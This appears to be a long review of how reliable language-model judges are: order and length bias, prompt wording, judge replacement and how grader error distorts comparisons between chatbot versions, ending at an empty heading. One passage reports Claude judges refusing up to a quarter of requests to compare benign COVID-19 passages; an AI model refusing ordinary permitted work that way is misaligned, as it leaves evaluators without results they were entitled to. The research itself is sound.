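Gemma changed its verdict on 78.8 percent of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. If those pairs are counted as ties, a 60 percent win rate on the consistent pairs would become 52 percent overall. Awuni and colleagues note that this rule removes verdicts based only on order but also discards any real preference on the pairs that flip.

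Dropping the flips avoids this shrinkage but leaves a different set of pairs, probably the easier ones. When Awuni and colleagues kept only consistent pairs, their measure of how much judges favor their own model family rose from 0.067 to 0.211. They don't treat the higher figure as a corrected estimate, because dropping flips also changes the mix of judges, with Qwen contributing many more consistent pairs than Gemma.

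Soumik tested the rule of counting flips as ties on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rule raised agreement with human labels by 4.7 percentage points, but the gain was no longer significant after correcting for the many combinations of judge and method tested. Some of the gain may also come from extra ties that matched ties in the human labels by chance.

### Fitting an order term

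A Bradley–Terry model gives each system a quality score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add an order effect for each judge:

log-odds that i beats j = score of i − score of j + order effect, if i comes first

log-odds that i beats j = score of i − score of j − order effect, if i comes second

In the example, X wins 80 percent of the time when first (log-odds of 1.39) and 30 percent when second (log-odds of −0.85). The difference in quality is half the sum of these log-odds, 0.27, and the order effect is half their gap, 1.12. Without the order effect, X's win rate would be 57 percent, the equivalent of log-odds of 0.27. The plain average is lower, at 55 percent, because averaging probabilities pulls them towards one half. For the same reason, Cai and colleagues warn against averaging the two orders before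 fitting a Bradley–Terry model.

The 57 percent figure depends on the assumption that order shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every prompt. That isn't true in the example, where order decides the verdict on half the prompts and has no effect on the rest. No procedure in the table can recover which answer the judge would otherwise have preferred on those 50 prompts.

The model can estimate the order effect without seeing every pair in both orders. Suppose X comes first against Y, Y comes first against Z, and Z comes first against X. Adding the three log-odds cancels the quality scores and leaves three times the order effect. But if every new system comes first against the same baseline, the comparisons form no loop, and the order effect can't be separated from the new systems' quality. Swapping the order on some of the pairs solves this.

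Zhang and colleagues fit a similar order term and tested it on simulated verdicts. For a judge biased towards the first slot, the true value was 2.0, but the estimate settled at 1.40. The estimate was in the right direction but 30 percent too low.

### Longer answers can be better answers

A judge that often picks the longer answer isn't necessarily biased, since the extra words may add a missing step or a useful warning. Researchers can separate the effects of length and quality by padding some answers and truncating others. Padding makes an answer longer without adding anything useful, so a judge that prefers the padded version is rewarding length. Truncation removes real content, so a good judge should prefer the full version. A judge that merely likes long answers would also prefer the full version, so researchers need both tests.

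In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded answers that contained lists by adding reworded copies of the list items. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model usually preferred the padded version, while GPT-4 rarely did. Norman and colleagues cite work from that period that attributed 20 to 40 percent of the variance to such effects.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues responded in 2024 with the length-controlled win rate, which they designed for AlpacaEval, a test that compares each system with a fixed baseline. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

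log-odds of a win = difference in quality + length coefficient × difference in length + effect of the prompt's difficulty

The length-controlled win rate is the win rate that the regression model predicts when the difference in length is set to zero. Leaving prompt difficulty aside, suppose that a system's quality adds 0.1 to its log-odds of winning and its longer answers add 0.5. Its raw win rate is 65 percent, and its length-controlled win rate is 52 percent.

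The correction is fair if the judge was rewarding length for its own sake. But if a system's answers were longer because they included more useful detail, the regression may attribute the benefit of that detail to length and wrongly lower the system's score. The regression estimates how two systems would compare at equal length, which may differ from how useful their actual answers are relative to each other.

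### Two results from 2026 that disagree

Norman and colleagues found that the Pearson correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that length bias has become a much smaller practical concern, but they limit the claim to their own prompt and measure.

Soumik used padding and truncation instead. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The length score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so a judge that always declares a tie scores zero. Norman and colleagues tested the same five judges:

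| Judge | Length score on expanded answers (Soumik) | Length correlation on MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

In Soumik's paper, Llama and the two Gemini models favored the longer version, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter one. On 25 pairs in which one answer was truncated, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88 percent of the time. The paper says every model preferred concise answers, but the scores for Llama and both Gemini models contradict that.

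With only 50 pairs, the small scores are uncertain. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs, which could be due to chance unless most of its verdicts were ties. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are net differences of 22 and 20 pairs, which are unlikely to be due to chance.

Order could have inflated some of these scores. The longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, so a judge that always picked the first answer would have a length score of +0.36 even if length had no effect on its choices. This could have raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had one of the largest leans in the study by Norman and colleagues. Order is less likely to explain the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose lean was almost zero.

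An expanded answer may also be clearer than the original, in which case preferring it isn't a bias. Human ratings of the same pairs would help distinguish the two. Soumik collected human ratings for a similar test of formatting, in which both answers had the same content. Two annotators chose the version with headings and lists 57 percent of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time. Longer answers often have more headings and lists, so in ordinary data a preference for formatting can look like a preference for length.

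### Can a correlation detect length bias?

If the answers in each pair are equally good, a strong length bias can be detected from the correlation between a judge's verdict and which answer is longer. If there are no ties, Llama's score corresponds to picking the longer answer 72 percent of the time, which would give a correlation of 0.44. Even if the bias affected only one pair in ten, the correlation would be about 0.04, several times the largest value that Norman and colleagues found.

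But answers on MT-Bench differ in quality. If the longer answer is better in 60 percent of pairs, a judge that always picks the better answer will show a correlation of 0.20 between length and verdict, even with no length bias. A correlation near zero could therefore mean that length matters neither to quality nor to the judge, or that the judge's preference for short answers cancels out the real advantage of long ones.

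The published correlations are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs, verdicts unrelated to length would typically have a correlation of about 0.016, positive or negative, by chance, but the 21 published values average 0.003. The judges all saw the same pairs, so their correlations should be similar, but those of two judges that disagreed on a tenth of the pairs would still typically differ by about 0.01. Most of the published values are much closer together than that.

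A mismatch in the coding could explain this. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders. If their program recorded which slot won but always subtracted the lengths in the original order, a pair where the judge picked the same answer both times would count once as a win for the longer answer and once as a win for the shorter one. The correlation would then be close to zero for any judge that rarely changes its choice when the order changes, however strongly it favored long answers. This is only a hypothesis, but it could be tested with the individual judgments that Norman and colleagues plan to release.

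A better measure for ordinary data compares how often a judge and human raters pick the longer answer in the same pairs. If the judge picks the longer answer 70 percent of the time and people pick it 60 percent, the judge's extra preference for length is 10 points. This comparison still treats human preference as the standard, although annotators often disagree about length.

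## How much do the judge prompt and the choice of judge change the result?

A good judge should ignore prompt edits that aren't meant to change the question, such as an added line break, a typo or a synonym. Its grades should also stay much the same when only the format changes, for example when the rubric lists the best score first or uses letters instead of numbers. But if the evaluator changes the criterion itself, its grades should reflect the change. Judges can react too much to wording and format or too little to a new criterion, and how badly they fail depends heavily on which model does the judging.

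### The same question in other words

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of wording by giving 25 judges 880 items from existing data sets with human labels. Depending on the item, the judge decided whether a statement was true, rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, picked the more relevant of two passages, or picked the better of two chatbot answers. Each item came with two instructions that differed only in wording. For example, the judge had to answer YES or NO to "Is this statement factually correct?" under one instruction and to "Is the following statement accurate?" under the other.

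Since a judge may change its verdict even when nothing in the prompt has changed, the researchers also sent the same prompts again and subtracted that effect:

cost of rewording = agreement between two runs of one prompt − agreement between the two wordings

Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated 99.8 percent of its coherence ratings when given the same prompt again, but only 79.2 percent when the wording changed, a drop of 20.6 percentage points. The averages below exclude judges that repeated fewer than 90 percent of their verdicts on a task.

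| Task | Possible verdicts | Judges counted | Average cost of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 points |
| Truth of a statement | Yes or no | 24 | 5.7 points |
| Better chatbot answer | A or B | 20 | 4.5 points |
| More relevant passage | A or B | 24 | 3.4 points |

Coherence stands out largely because of its five-point scale, which gives a rating more ways to change. Merging 4 and 5 into "high" and the other scores into "low" reduced the effect from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most of the changed ratings had moved by a single point. Like flips caused by answer order, such moves shift a system's average only if most go the same way.

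Several of the 25 judges come from the same developer and probably share weaknesses, so Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped them by developer before testing the averages. They had set 2 points as the smallest loss that matters in practice, but only after seeing the first judge's results. The losses for coherence and truth were clearly above that threshold, while those for the other two tasks could be below it. Larger models weren't consistently more stable. Among Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the loss did not fall steadily with size on any task.

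A small drop in agreement after rewording the prompt is reassuring only if the judge is consistent to begin with. Suppose a judge's chance of answering YES falls from 70 to 40 percent on every item when the wording changes. Two runs of the same prompt then agree 55 percent of the time on average, and two runs with different wordings agree 46 percent of the time, a drop of 9 points. If a perfectly repeatable judge instead changes its verdict from YES to NO on 30 percent of the items, its YES rate falls by the same 30 points, but its agreement drops by 30 points, from 100 to 70 percent.

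This happened when the researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent harness, a program that sent it items in batches of fifty and did not let them set the temperature. The judge became less stable, repeating only 68.4 percent of its coherence ratings on an identical prompt and 56.0 percent on a reworded one. Yet the gap between the two rates, which is the effect of rewording, fell from 20.6 to 12.4 points.

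The measurement depends on the two wordings meaning the same thing. The researchers used a program to check that both request the same labels in the same direction, but nobody independently judged whether the 40 pairs of instructions are equivalent. They withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark partly because one of its instructions asked whether a response contained errors. A judge that answered both wordings correctly would say YES to one and NO to the other, which the benchmark counted as instability.

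### Is the parser to blame?

Hua and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the prompt sensitivity reported for language models comes from rigid scoring of their answers. They studied models that answer test questions, but the argument could apply to judges too. If a judge writes "the first passage" instead of "A", a strict parser finds no verdict. A prompt that ends with "Answer A or B only" will probably produce fewer such replies than one that ends with "Answer A or B", so the recorded verdicts can differ between the two prompts even if the judge picks the same passage under both.

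JudgeSense uses a strict parser and counts an unreadable reply as a disagreement, which could inflate its estimate. Bellibatlu and colleagues respond that strict parsing protects the estimate from lenient matching, but this does not address the objection that strictness itself could inflate it.

The published rates of unreadable replies are better evidence. On coherence, 18 of the 19 judges produced no unreadable replies, and the other produced 0.2 percent. On the truth of statements, 17 judges produced none, and those 17 lost an average of 6.7 points from rewording, more than the 5.7 for all the judges counted. The parser therefore can't explain the two largest effects.

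Parsing failures may explain part of the small effect on relevance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable replies 32.7 percent of the time under one set of wordings and 12.2 percent under the other, so the researchers excluded it from the average for that task. Four of the judges they kept gave unreadable replies between 5 and 10 percent of the time.

### Typos, line breaks and synonyms

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested smaller edits on seven judges. They misspelled five prominent words in the prompt, inserted three line breaks, or replaced five verbs or adjectives with synonyms. They analysed the scores with item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the graded answer takes the place of the student, and each version of the prompt takes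 the place of an exam question:

P(score of k or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (quality − threshold for k)))

Each answer has one quality value across all versions of the prompt. The thresholds measure how strict the judge is under a given version, and *a* measures how closely its scores follow quality. The model estimates all of these from the judge's scores, so "quality" means quality according to that judge.

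Choi and colleagues then calculate two numbers. The first, prompt consistency, is how much the spread in quality among answers with the same score differs between versions of the prompt, calculated as a standard deviation divided by a mean. Lower is better, and they accept values up to 0.10. The second, marginal reliability, is the share of the variance in estimated quality that reflects differences between answers rather than uncertainty in the estimates, and they require at least 0.70.

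GPT-4o passed both tests on 6 of 14 text criteria, and Qwen3 30B passed both on none. The same judge could do well on one criterion and badly on another. GPT-4o-mini's prompt consistency when grading summaries was 0.04 for relevance and 0.60 for fluency. On images, no judge passed because prompt consistency ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, although marginal reliability was always at least 0.80.

Prompt consistency doesn't show how many scores changed. If a typo lowered every score by one point, from 2–5 to 1–4, answers that shared a score would still share one, and the measure would be a perfect zero. Similarly, higher marginal reliability doesn't necessarily mean that scores are more valid. Marginal reliability rose from 0.57–0.87 to 0.90–0.95 when the researchers replaced a three-point scale for dialogues with a five-point one, but the new scores may not have been more valid.

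### Rubric order, score labels and reference answers

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) compares a standard judge prompt with altered versions. The standard prompt lists the rubric from score 1 to score 5. The altered versions list it from 5 to 1 or in random order, replace the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals, or add a reference answer labelled with a score of 5. The table shows how many scores changed on 2,780 responses from BiGGen Bench, a set of varied writing and reasoning tasks with human ratings.

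| Judge | From 5 to 1 | Random order | Letter grades | Roman numerals | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% | 37.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% | 36.5% |

These rates probably overstate the effect of the format. The researchers set the temperature to zero but did not rerun the unchanged prompt, so some of the changes might have occurred even with the same prompt.

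The changes also had little effect on how well the judges agreed with people. With a different rubric order or different labels, no judge's rank correlation with the human ratings on BiGGen Bench moved by more than about 0.03. The rubric order that changed 46 percent of Qwen3 8B's scores raised its correlation from 0.51 to 0.52. Most of the scores that changed moved by only one point, and a shift that affects all responses equally doesn't change a correlation.

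Li, Dou and colleagues recommend unconventional formats, such as a rubric that starts with the best score, because they sometimes raised the correlation with human ratings. The gains are small and depend on the judge. Roman numerals raised GPT-4o's correlation by 0.008 and lowered Qwen3 32B's by 0.028. The researchers also advise against a random rubric order, but among the five prompts without a reference answer, it gave GPT-4o its highest correlation on BiGGen Bench.

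The reference answer changed the most scores for every judge except Qwen3 8B, but it also shows the judge what a good answer contains, so it's more than a change of format. It generally brought the scores closer to the human ratings. Reference answers labelled with a score from 1 to 4 were less useful, because DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give other responses the same score as the reference. Many changed scores can therefore mean better or worse grading, and finding out which requires comparing the scores with trusted labels.

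An even smaller change can affect many scores. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, a study of panels of judges, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the list of valid scores from the prompt for grading summaries. About 30 percent of scores moved by one point, averaged over the judges and data sets. The researchers still consider their system highly robust, partly because Gemini 2.5 Pro either matched the human score under both prompts or missed it under both on 439 of 495 items (89 percent). But that figure counts a score as stable even if it moved from one wrong value to another. The researchers also didn't repeat the unchanged prompt, so the 30 percent may include variation that would have occurred anyway.

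### When the criterion is reversed

A judge that ignored its prompt would do very well on all these stability tests. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether verdicts change when they should, using HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by clinicians. For 1,000 conversations, they reversed the meaning of a criterion and left the chatbot's reply unchanged. A reply that met the original criterion should fail the reversed one, and vice versa. The verdict reversed for only 16.8 percent of replies written by Gemma 7B and 32.2 percent of those written by Llama 3.1 8B.

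The judge was Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, while Gemma and Llama only wrote the replies. The result is therefore weak evidence about the larger models that evaluators often use as judges.

Flaws in the reversed criteria may also have caused failures. Another small model, Mistral 7B, wrote them, and the researchers checked them by hand but do not report how many were true opposites. In nearly all the failures, 824 of 832 for Gemma and 646 of 677 for Llama, the judge marked the reply as failing both criteria, which can be correct. For example, a reply that never mentions a doctor fails both "tells the user to see a doctor today" and the reversed criterion "tells the user not to see a doctor". Only a strict negation, such as "does not tell the user to see a doctor today", guarantees that the verdict should change.

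A second experiment suggests that the judge was weak even with ordinary criteria. Mistral 7B wrote pairs of replies, one meant to satisfy a criterion and the other meant to violate it, which gave 493 usable pairs. The judge passed 59 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second, for a Youden's J of about 0.20 if the replies were as intended. A judge that can barely tell good replies from bad ones will often miss a reversal too, even if it uses the criterion. The judge also ran at a temperature of 1, which adds random changes of verdict.

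Bagaria and colleagues also found that a classifier could predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone, with a balanced accuracy between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the replies. They suspect that the wording of a criterion affects the judge's verdicts, but they acknowledge that some criteria may be harder to meet. For example, if most chatbots don't ask about a patient's other medicines, anyone could predict that a reply will fail a criterion that requires asking about them.

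Other judges do respond to a changed criterion, including all three in Rodrigues's travel-planning study. The HealthBench result is a good reason to test a judge with reversed criteria before using it, but poor evidence that judges in general ignore their rubrics. A convincing test would use stronger judges and strict negations that clinicians had checked.

### Does the judge matter more than the prompt?

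*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) varied both the judge and the prompt. Four open models scored answers in 27 languages on a scale of 1 to 5, using up to nine prompting strategies. These included adding example grades, asking for reasoning first, assigning the judge a role, and translating the instructions into the language of the answer. The study produced about 1.07 million scores, mostly for reference answers written by people.

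The researchers calculated how much of the total variance in scores each factor explains:

| Source of variance | All tasks | Translation | Summaries | Question answering | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 8.7% | 0.6% | 43.8% | 25.1% | 22.2% |
| Prompting strategy | 1.2% | 0.7% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Interaction of the two | 5.6% | 1.7% | 16.5% | 24.7% | 29.7% |

Across all tasks, the choice of judge explains about seven times as much variance as the prompting strategy. The interaction between them, which is the variance that depends on the particular combination of judge and prompt, is nearly five times as large as the effect of the strategy alone. For example, writing the instructions in the language of the answer raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points but lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Averaging the two changes gives a gain of about a quarter of a point, which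 understates the effect on Gemma 3 and hides the drop for Aya Expanse.

A prompt tuned on one judge may do nothing for another, or make its grading worse. It's more likely to carry over between related models. Across the different strategies, the average scores from two Qwen models had a correlation of 0.82, while Gemma's correlations with the other three judges were between −0.17 and 0.03. Each correlation uses at most nine strategies, so only the large contrast is informative.

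Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked judges that already had detailed instructions for grading dialogues to reason step by step before grading. Prompt consistency improved on four of five criteria for Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B, but worsened on all five for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3 30B. Each consistency value comes from only four versions of a prompt, so individual changes could be due to chance. Still, the results don't support a general rule that reasoning makes a judge more stable.

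The seven-to-one ratio depends on which judges and prompts the researchers chose. With the plainest prompt, Gemma, one of the four judges, gave human-written answers to questions an average of only 2.29 out of 5, whereas average scores for that task were generally above 4.5. With other prompts, its scores were in the same range as those of the other judges. The gain of 0.83 points is measured from the plainest prompt, so part of it is probably due to Gemma's very low scores with that prompt. Gemma may also account for much of the interaction.

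The ratio also describes the level of the scores rather than the ranking of systems. If one judge is uniformly stricter than another, the judge's share of the variance rises, but, as with human raters, the gap between two systems that the same judge grades doesn't change. Changing the judge affects that gap only if the judges differ in how they treat the two systems, and that difference can sometimes reverse a conclusion.

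### Replacing the judge

Evaluators replace judges when a cheaper model appears or a provider retires the old one. The new judge may use the scale differently. In the experiments by Li, Dou and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 gave the top score to more than half of the responses, while Mistral Small tended to give a 4.

The new judge may also be good at one kind of text and poor at another. Li, Wang and colleagues had ten models grade the completeness of summaries and compared the scores with human ratings, using Kendall's rank correlation:

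| Judge | SummEval | UniSumEval | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.02 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

On SummEval, the smaller GPT-OSS model's scores were unrelated to the human ratings, but an evaluator who tested only on UniSumEval or TL;DR could reasonably replace the larger model with it. DeepSeek-R1 was the best of the three judges on SummEval and the worst on the other two datasets. The test sets are fairly small, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

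On safety-related questions, the effect of replacing a judge depends on the criterion and the items. Young and Moody used five judges to sort security prompts, and kappa was much higher on some benchmarks than on others. If the benchmarks contain a similar mix of prompts, replacing one of these judges would change more labels where kappa is lower. Agreement between two judges on one safety criterion is therefore weak evidence that they are interchangeable on another.

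Some judges also decline to grade sensitive material. The relevance items in JudgeSense were passages about COVID-19, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7 percent of requests to compare them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. As with abstentions, dropping the refused items leaves judges with different sets of items, and the dropped items are probably the most sensitive. Counting refusals as formatting errors would hide why the judge gave no verdict.

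Newer judges were not consistently more stable when the prompt was reworded. Agreement on coherence fell by 29.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 6.2 for the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, but it fell by 33.0 points for Llama 4 Scout and 22.0 for the older Llama 3.3 70B. Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusion about newer models in general, because models from different years also differ in size and training.

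A judge can change while its name stays the same. In the agent harness, the names "Sonnet" and "Opus" pointed to later versions than the ones the researchers had tested directly, so they could compare the harness with direct testing only for Haiku. Evaluators can detect such changes by recording, with every verdict, the exact version that the provider reports.

Scores from an old and a new judge can be compared over time only if both judges have graded some of the same answers. Suppose the old judge passed 70 percent of a chatbot's answers last year, and the new judge passes 76 percent of the current version's answers. If the new judge also passes 75 percent of last year's saved answers, the chatbot improved by only one point on the new judge's scale, and the other five points of the increase come from the change of judge.

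## When does grader error hide a real difference, and when does it create a false one?

The measured difference between the old and new versions of a chatbot can be wrong even when the same judge grades both. If the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both versions, the measured difference is smaller than the true one but in the right direction. If the judge's error rates differ between the versions, the measured difference can be too small, too large or in the wrong direction, or it can appear when there is no true difference.

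### The judged difference, term by term

The rate of bad answers a judge reports for each version includes both the bad answers it catches and the clean ones it flags by mistake. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is its sensitivity, its false-positive rate (FPR) is 1 minus its specificity, and Youden's J is TPR minus FPR.

Suppose first that the judge has the same error rates on both versions. Subtracting one judged rate from the other leaves J times the true difference. Now let the error rates change. A higher TPR adds flags among the new version's bad answers, and a higher FPR adds flags among its clean ones. The full formula is therefore

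judged difference = J(old) × true difference + change in TPR × new true rate + change in FPR × (1 − new true rate)

The first term shrinks the true difference, because J is below 1 for any imperfect judge. Statisticians call this attenuation. The other two terms are the differential error. If together they have the opposite sign from the true difference and are larger in size than J times that difference, the measured difference has the wrong sign.

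The first section described a claim that a change to a chatbot had raised an unwanted behaviour, agreeing with a user's factual mistake, from 10 to 20 percent of answers. The judge had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 on the old version. What it reports depends on its error rates on the new one:

| Judge's error rates on the new version | True rate | Judged rate | Judged change |
|---|---|---|---|
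| Unchanged | 10% to 20% | 27% to 34% | +7 points |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.70 | 10% to 20% | 27% to 30% | +3 points |
| Specificity rises to 0.90 | 10% to 20% | 27% to 26% | −1 point |
| Specificity falls to 0.75 | 10% to 10% | 27% to 31.5% | +4.5 points |

If the grader's error rates stay the same, a true rise of 10 points is measured as 7. The relative change shrinks much more because false alarms raise both measured rates, so a doubling looks like a rise of about a quarter.

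In the third row, the judge is more accurate on the new version than on the old one, which makes the comparison less accurate. The first term is still +7 points, but the drop in false alarms subtracts 0.10 × 0.80, or 8 points. False alarms could drop like this if the old version often opened with "Good point" before correcting the user, which the judge misclassified as agreement, and the new version no longer did. If instead only the new version often opened this way, the measured rate of the behaviour could rise although nothing relevant had changed, as in the last row.

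When a behaviour is rare, changes in a grader's specificity affect the measured rate more than changes in its sensitivity, because most answers don't show the behaviour and specificity applies to all of those. If 20% of answers show it, a 20-point fall in sensitivity lowers the measured rate by 4 points, while a 10-point rise in specificity lowers it by 8. Sensitivity matters more when most answers have the property being measured, as when a judge counts correct answers.

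### How a real effect gets lost

Equal error rates can't create a difference between two versions with the same true rate, beyond the false positives expected from any statistical test, but they make a real difference harder to detect. Suppose an evaluator grades a separate set of answers from each version and wants an 80 percent chance of a significant result at the usual 5 percent level. To detect the rise from 10 to 20 percent, the evaluator would need about 200 answers per version with a perfect grader. With the judge that has a J of 0.70, the evaluator would need about 675, because the measured difference is smaller and rates nearer 50 percent vary more from sample to sample. With 200 answers per version, the chance of detecting the rise is 81 percent with a perfect grader and 33 percent with this judge.

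Numerical scores behave differently. If a grader's error averages zero for every answer, it leaves the expected difference between two systems' mean scores unchanged. But the error spreads the scores out, and researchers often report an effect relative to that spread:

standardised effect = difference in means / standard deviation of scores

The observed standard deviation is the true one divided by the square root of reliability, so

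observed standardised effect = true standardised effect × √reliability

Yagubyan found a reliability of 0.58 for a single score from GPT-4o-mini. At that reliability, an effect of 0.50 shrinks to 0.38, and the evaluator needs about 1.7 times as many answers (1/0.58), or about 108 per version instead of 63. Two studies of the same change can therefore report different standardised effects just because one used a noisier grader.

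Binary verdicts lack this protection because the errors on any one answer can't average out to zero. A judge can only err on a bad answer by passing it and on a clean one by flagging it. Scores at the ends of a short scale have the same problem, since a grader who misjudges an answer that deserves the lowest score can only score it too high.

Random error weakens correlations between sets of comparisons, as it did those between a judge and individual doctors. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* deals with a decision that software companies face, whether to release a change because it scored well in an automatic evaluation or to run an A/B test first, which gives the change to a random part of the users. A company can look at past changes and ask whether those that raised the evaluation score also improved the outcome for users. Both measured effects contain error, and if the two errors are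 independent,

observed squared correlation = true squared correlation × reliability of the evaluation effects × reliability of the user effects

In the paper's example, these are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, so the company would see a squared correlation of only 0.24. It might then abandon an evaluation that predicts user outcomes fairly well.

But noise isn't always the cause of a weak relationship. The same paper analyzes 183 headline experiments from the news site Upworthy, in which a model judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The reliabilities were 0.93 and 0.74, high enough for a strong relationship to show, yet the squared correlation with the change in clicks was only 0.02 after correction. A headline's clarity evidently had little to do with its clicks, and a more consistent judge wouldn't have changed that.

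### Three points of sensitivity

Differential error can be tiny and still decide a close comparison. In another example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, much better than the judge in the table above. A new version raises the true pass rate by 2 points, to 65 percent. But the judge is 3 points less sensitive to the new version's good answers. Its J on the old version is 0.85, so it reports

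0.85 × 2.0 − 0.03 × 65 = 1.70 − 1.95 = −0.25 points

The improvement looks like a slight decline. The numbers are invented, but a loss of sensitivity this small is hard to notice. An evaluator would need reference labels for about 1,800 good answers from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.87. A validation on 200 answers could easily miss a difference in the judge's accuracy large enough to reverse the result.

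Differences in task difficulty can also reverse a result, even if the judge treats both versions identically on every task. When two versions attempt the same tasks, the true difference depends only on the tasks that one solves and the other doesn't. Li shows that the expected judged difference is then

(tasks gained × J on those tasks − tasks lost × J on those tasks) / all tasks

Suppose a new version solves 30 of 250 tasks that the old one failed, and fails 20 that the old one solved, for a true gain of 4 points. If J is 0.3 on the tasks gained and 0.6 on the tasks lost, the expected change in the measured score is (9 − 12)/250, a fall of 1.2 points. An average J for the whole benchmark wouldn't reveal this reversal.

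### Twenty upgrades of coding agents

Li measured how often such errors affect real comparisons. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software bugs, and running a project's own tests shows whether an agent's code change (a patch) fixes the bug. Li took published patches for 250 of these bugs from 35 agents, which all used the same simple program, mini-SWE-agent, with different language models or settings. Li then used three models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol, as judges to predict from each bug report and patch whether the patch would work. Li picked 20 pairs of successive versions before collecting these verdicts.

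The judges were poor at spotting failures. For the median agent, Gemini and GPT-5 mini each accepted about 66 percent of the failed patches, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40 percent. Their error also depended on the agent. Li detected differential error in 32 of 60 comparisons (three judges on 20 pairs). In simulations of judges whose errors depended on the task but not on the agent, the detection rate was about 1 percent.

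On average, differential error favored the newer version by 6.8 points. The comparisons overstated the improvement by only 2.8 points, which implies that attenuation reduced the measured improvement by about 4 points. A judge's average error on comparisons can therefore look small because two larger errors partly cancel, and they may not cancel in the next comparison.

The judges favored newer versions mainly because they accepted the failed patches of stronger agents more often. On the same bugs, they accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Li found the same pattern in eight versions of another coding agent, OpenHands, though on the same 250 bugs. A strong model's failed patch may look more like a working one. To test whether agents persuade judges to accept bad patches, Li randomly added the agent's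 closing message to the judge prompt. Adding the message made no detectable difference on average.

A judge's errors matter to a developer if they would change a decision. In 8 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's verdicts showed a significant improvement where the test results were inconclusive, and in 3 the judge missed an improvement that the tests detected. For example, when a successor running at high effort replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the agent program also changed, the tests showed a change of −0.4 points (95 percent interval −5.2 to 4.4). GPT-5 mini's verdicts showed a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's showed a gain of 9.6, both significant.

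The eight improvements may be real even though the tests did not confirm them. Six also had a positive estimate in the tests, and 250 bugs are too few to establish a gain of a few points. No judge significantly reversed a result. The judges' decisions disagreed with the tests 18 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for Li's simulated judges with no differential error. This is probably because differential error favored the newer versions, which were usually better, and so offset some of the attenuation. If the newer versions had been worse, the same error would have hidden the decline.

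The tests can also be wrong. Another model, GPT-5.5, which saw the official fix but not the test results, disagreed with the tests on 23 percent of a sample of failed patches that most judges had accepted. Some of the judges' apparent false positives may therefore be working patches that failed an overly specific test. No human has yet reviewed the patches, and the study is a single-author preprint whose analysis plan was registered only in Li's private repository.

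Judge errors mostly hid real differences in a second data set, AgentRewardBench, where experts had labelled 1,106 attempts by four web-browsing agents. Fifteen automatic evaluators compared each pair of agents, giving 90 comparisons. In 27 of them, the evaluator missed a significant difference that the experts' labels showed, and in only 2 the evaluator reported one that the labels didn't support. Differential error helped here, because the evaluators were harsher on the failures of the weakest agent, Llama 3.3, which widened a real gap.

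### A judge that preferred the worse agent

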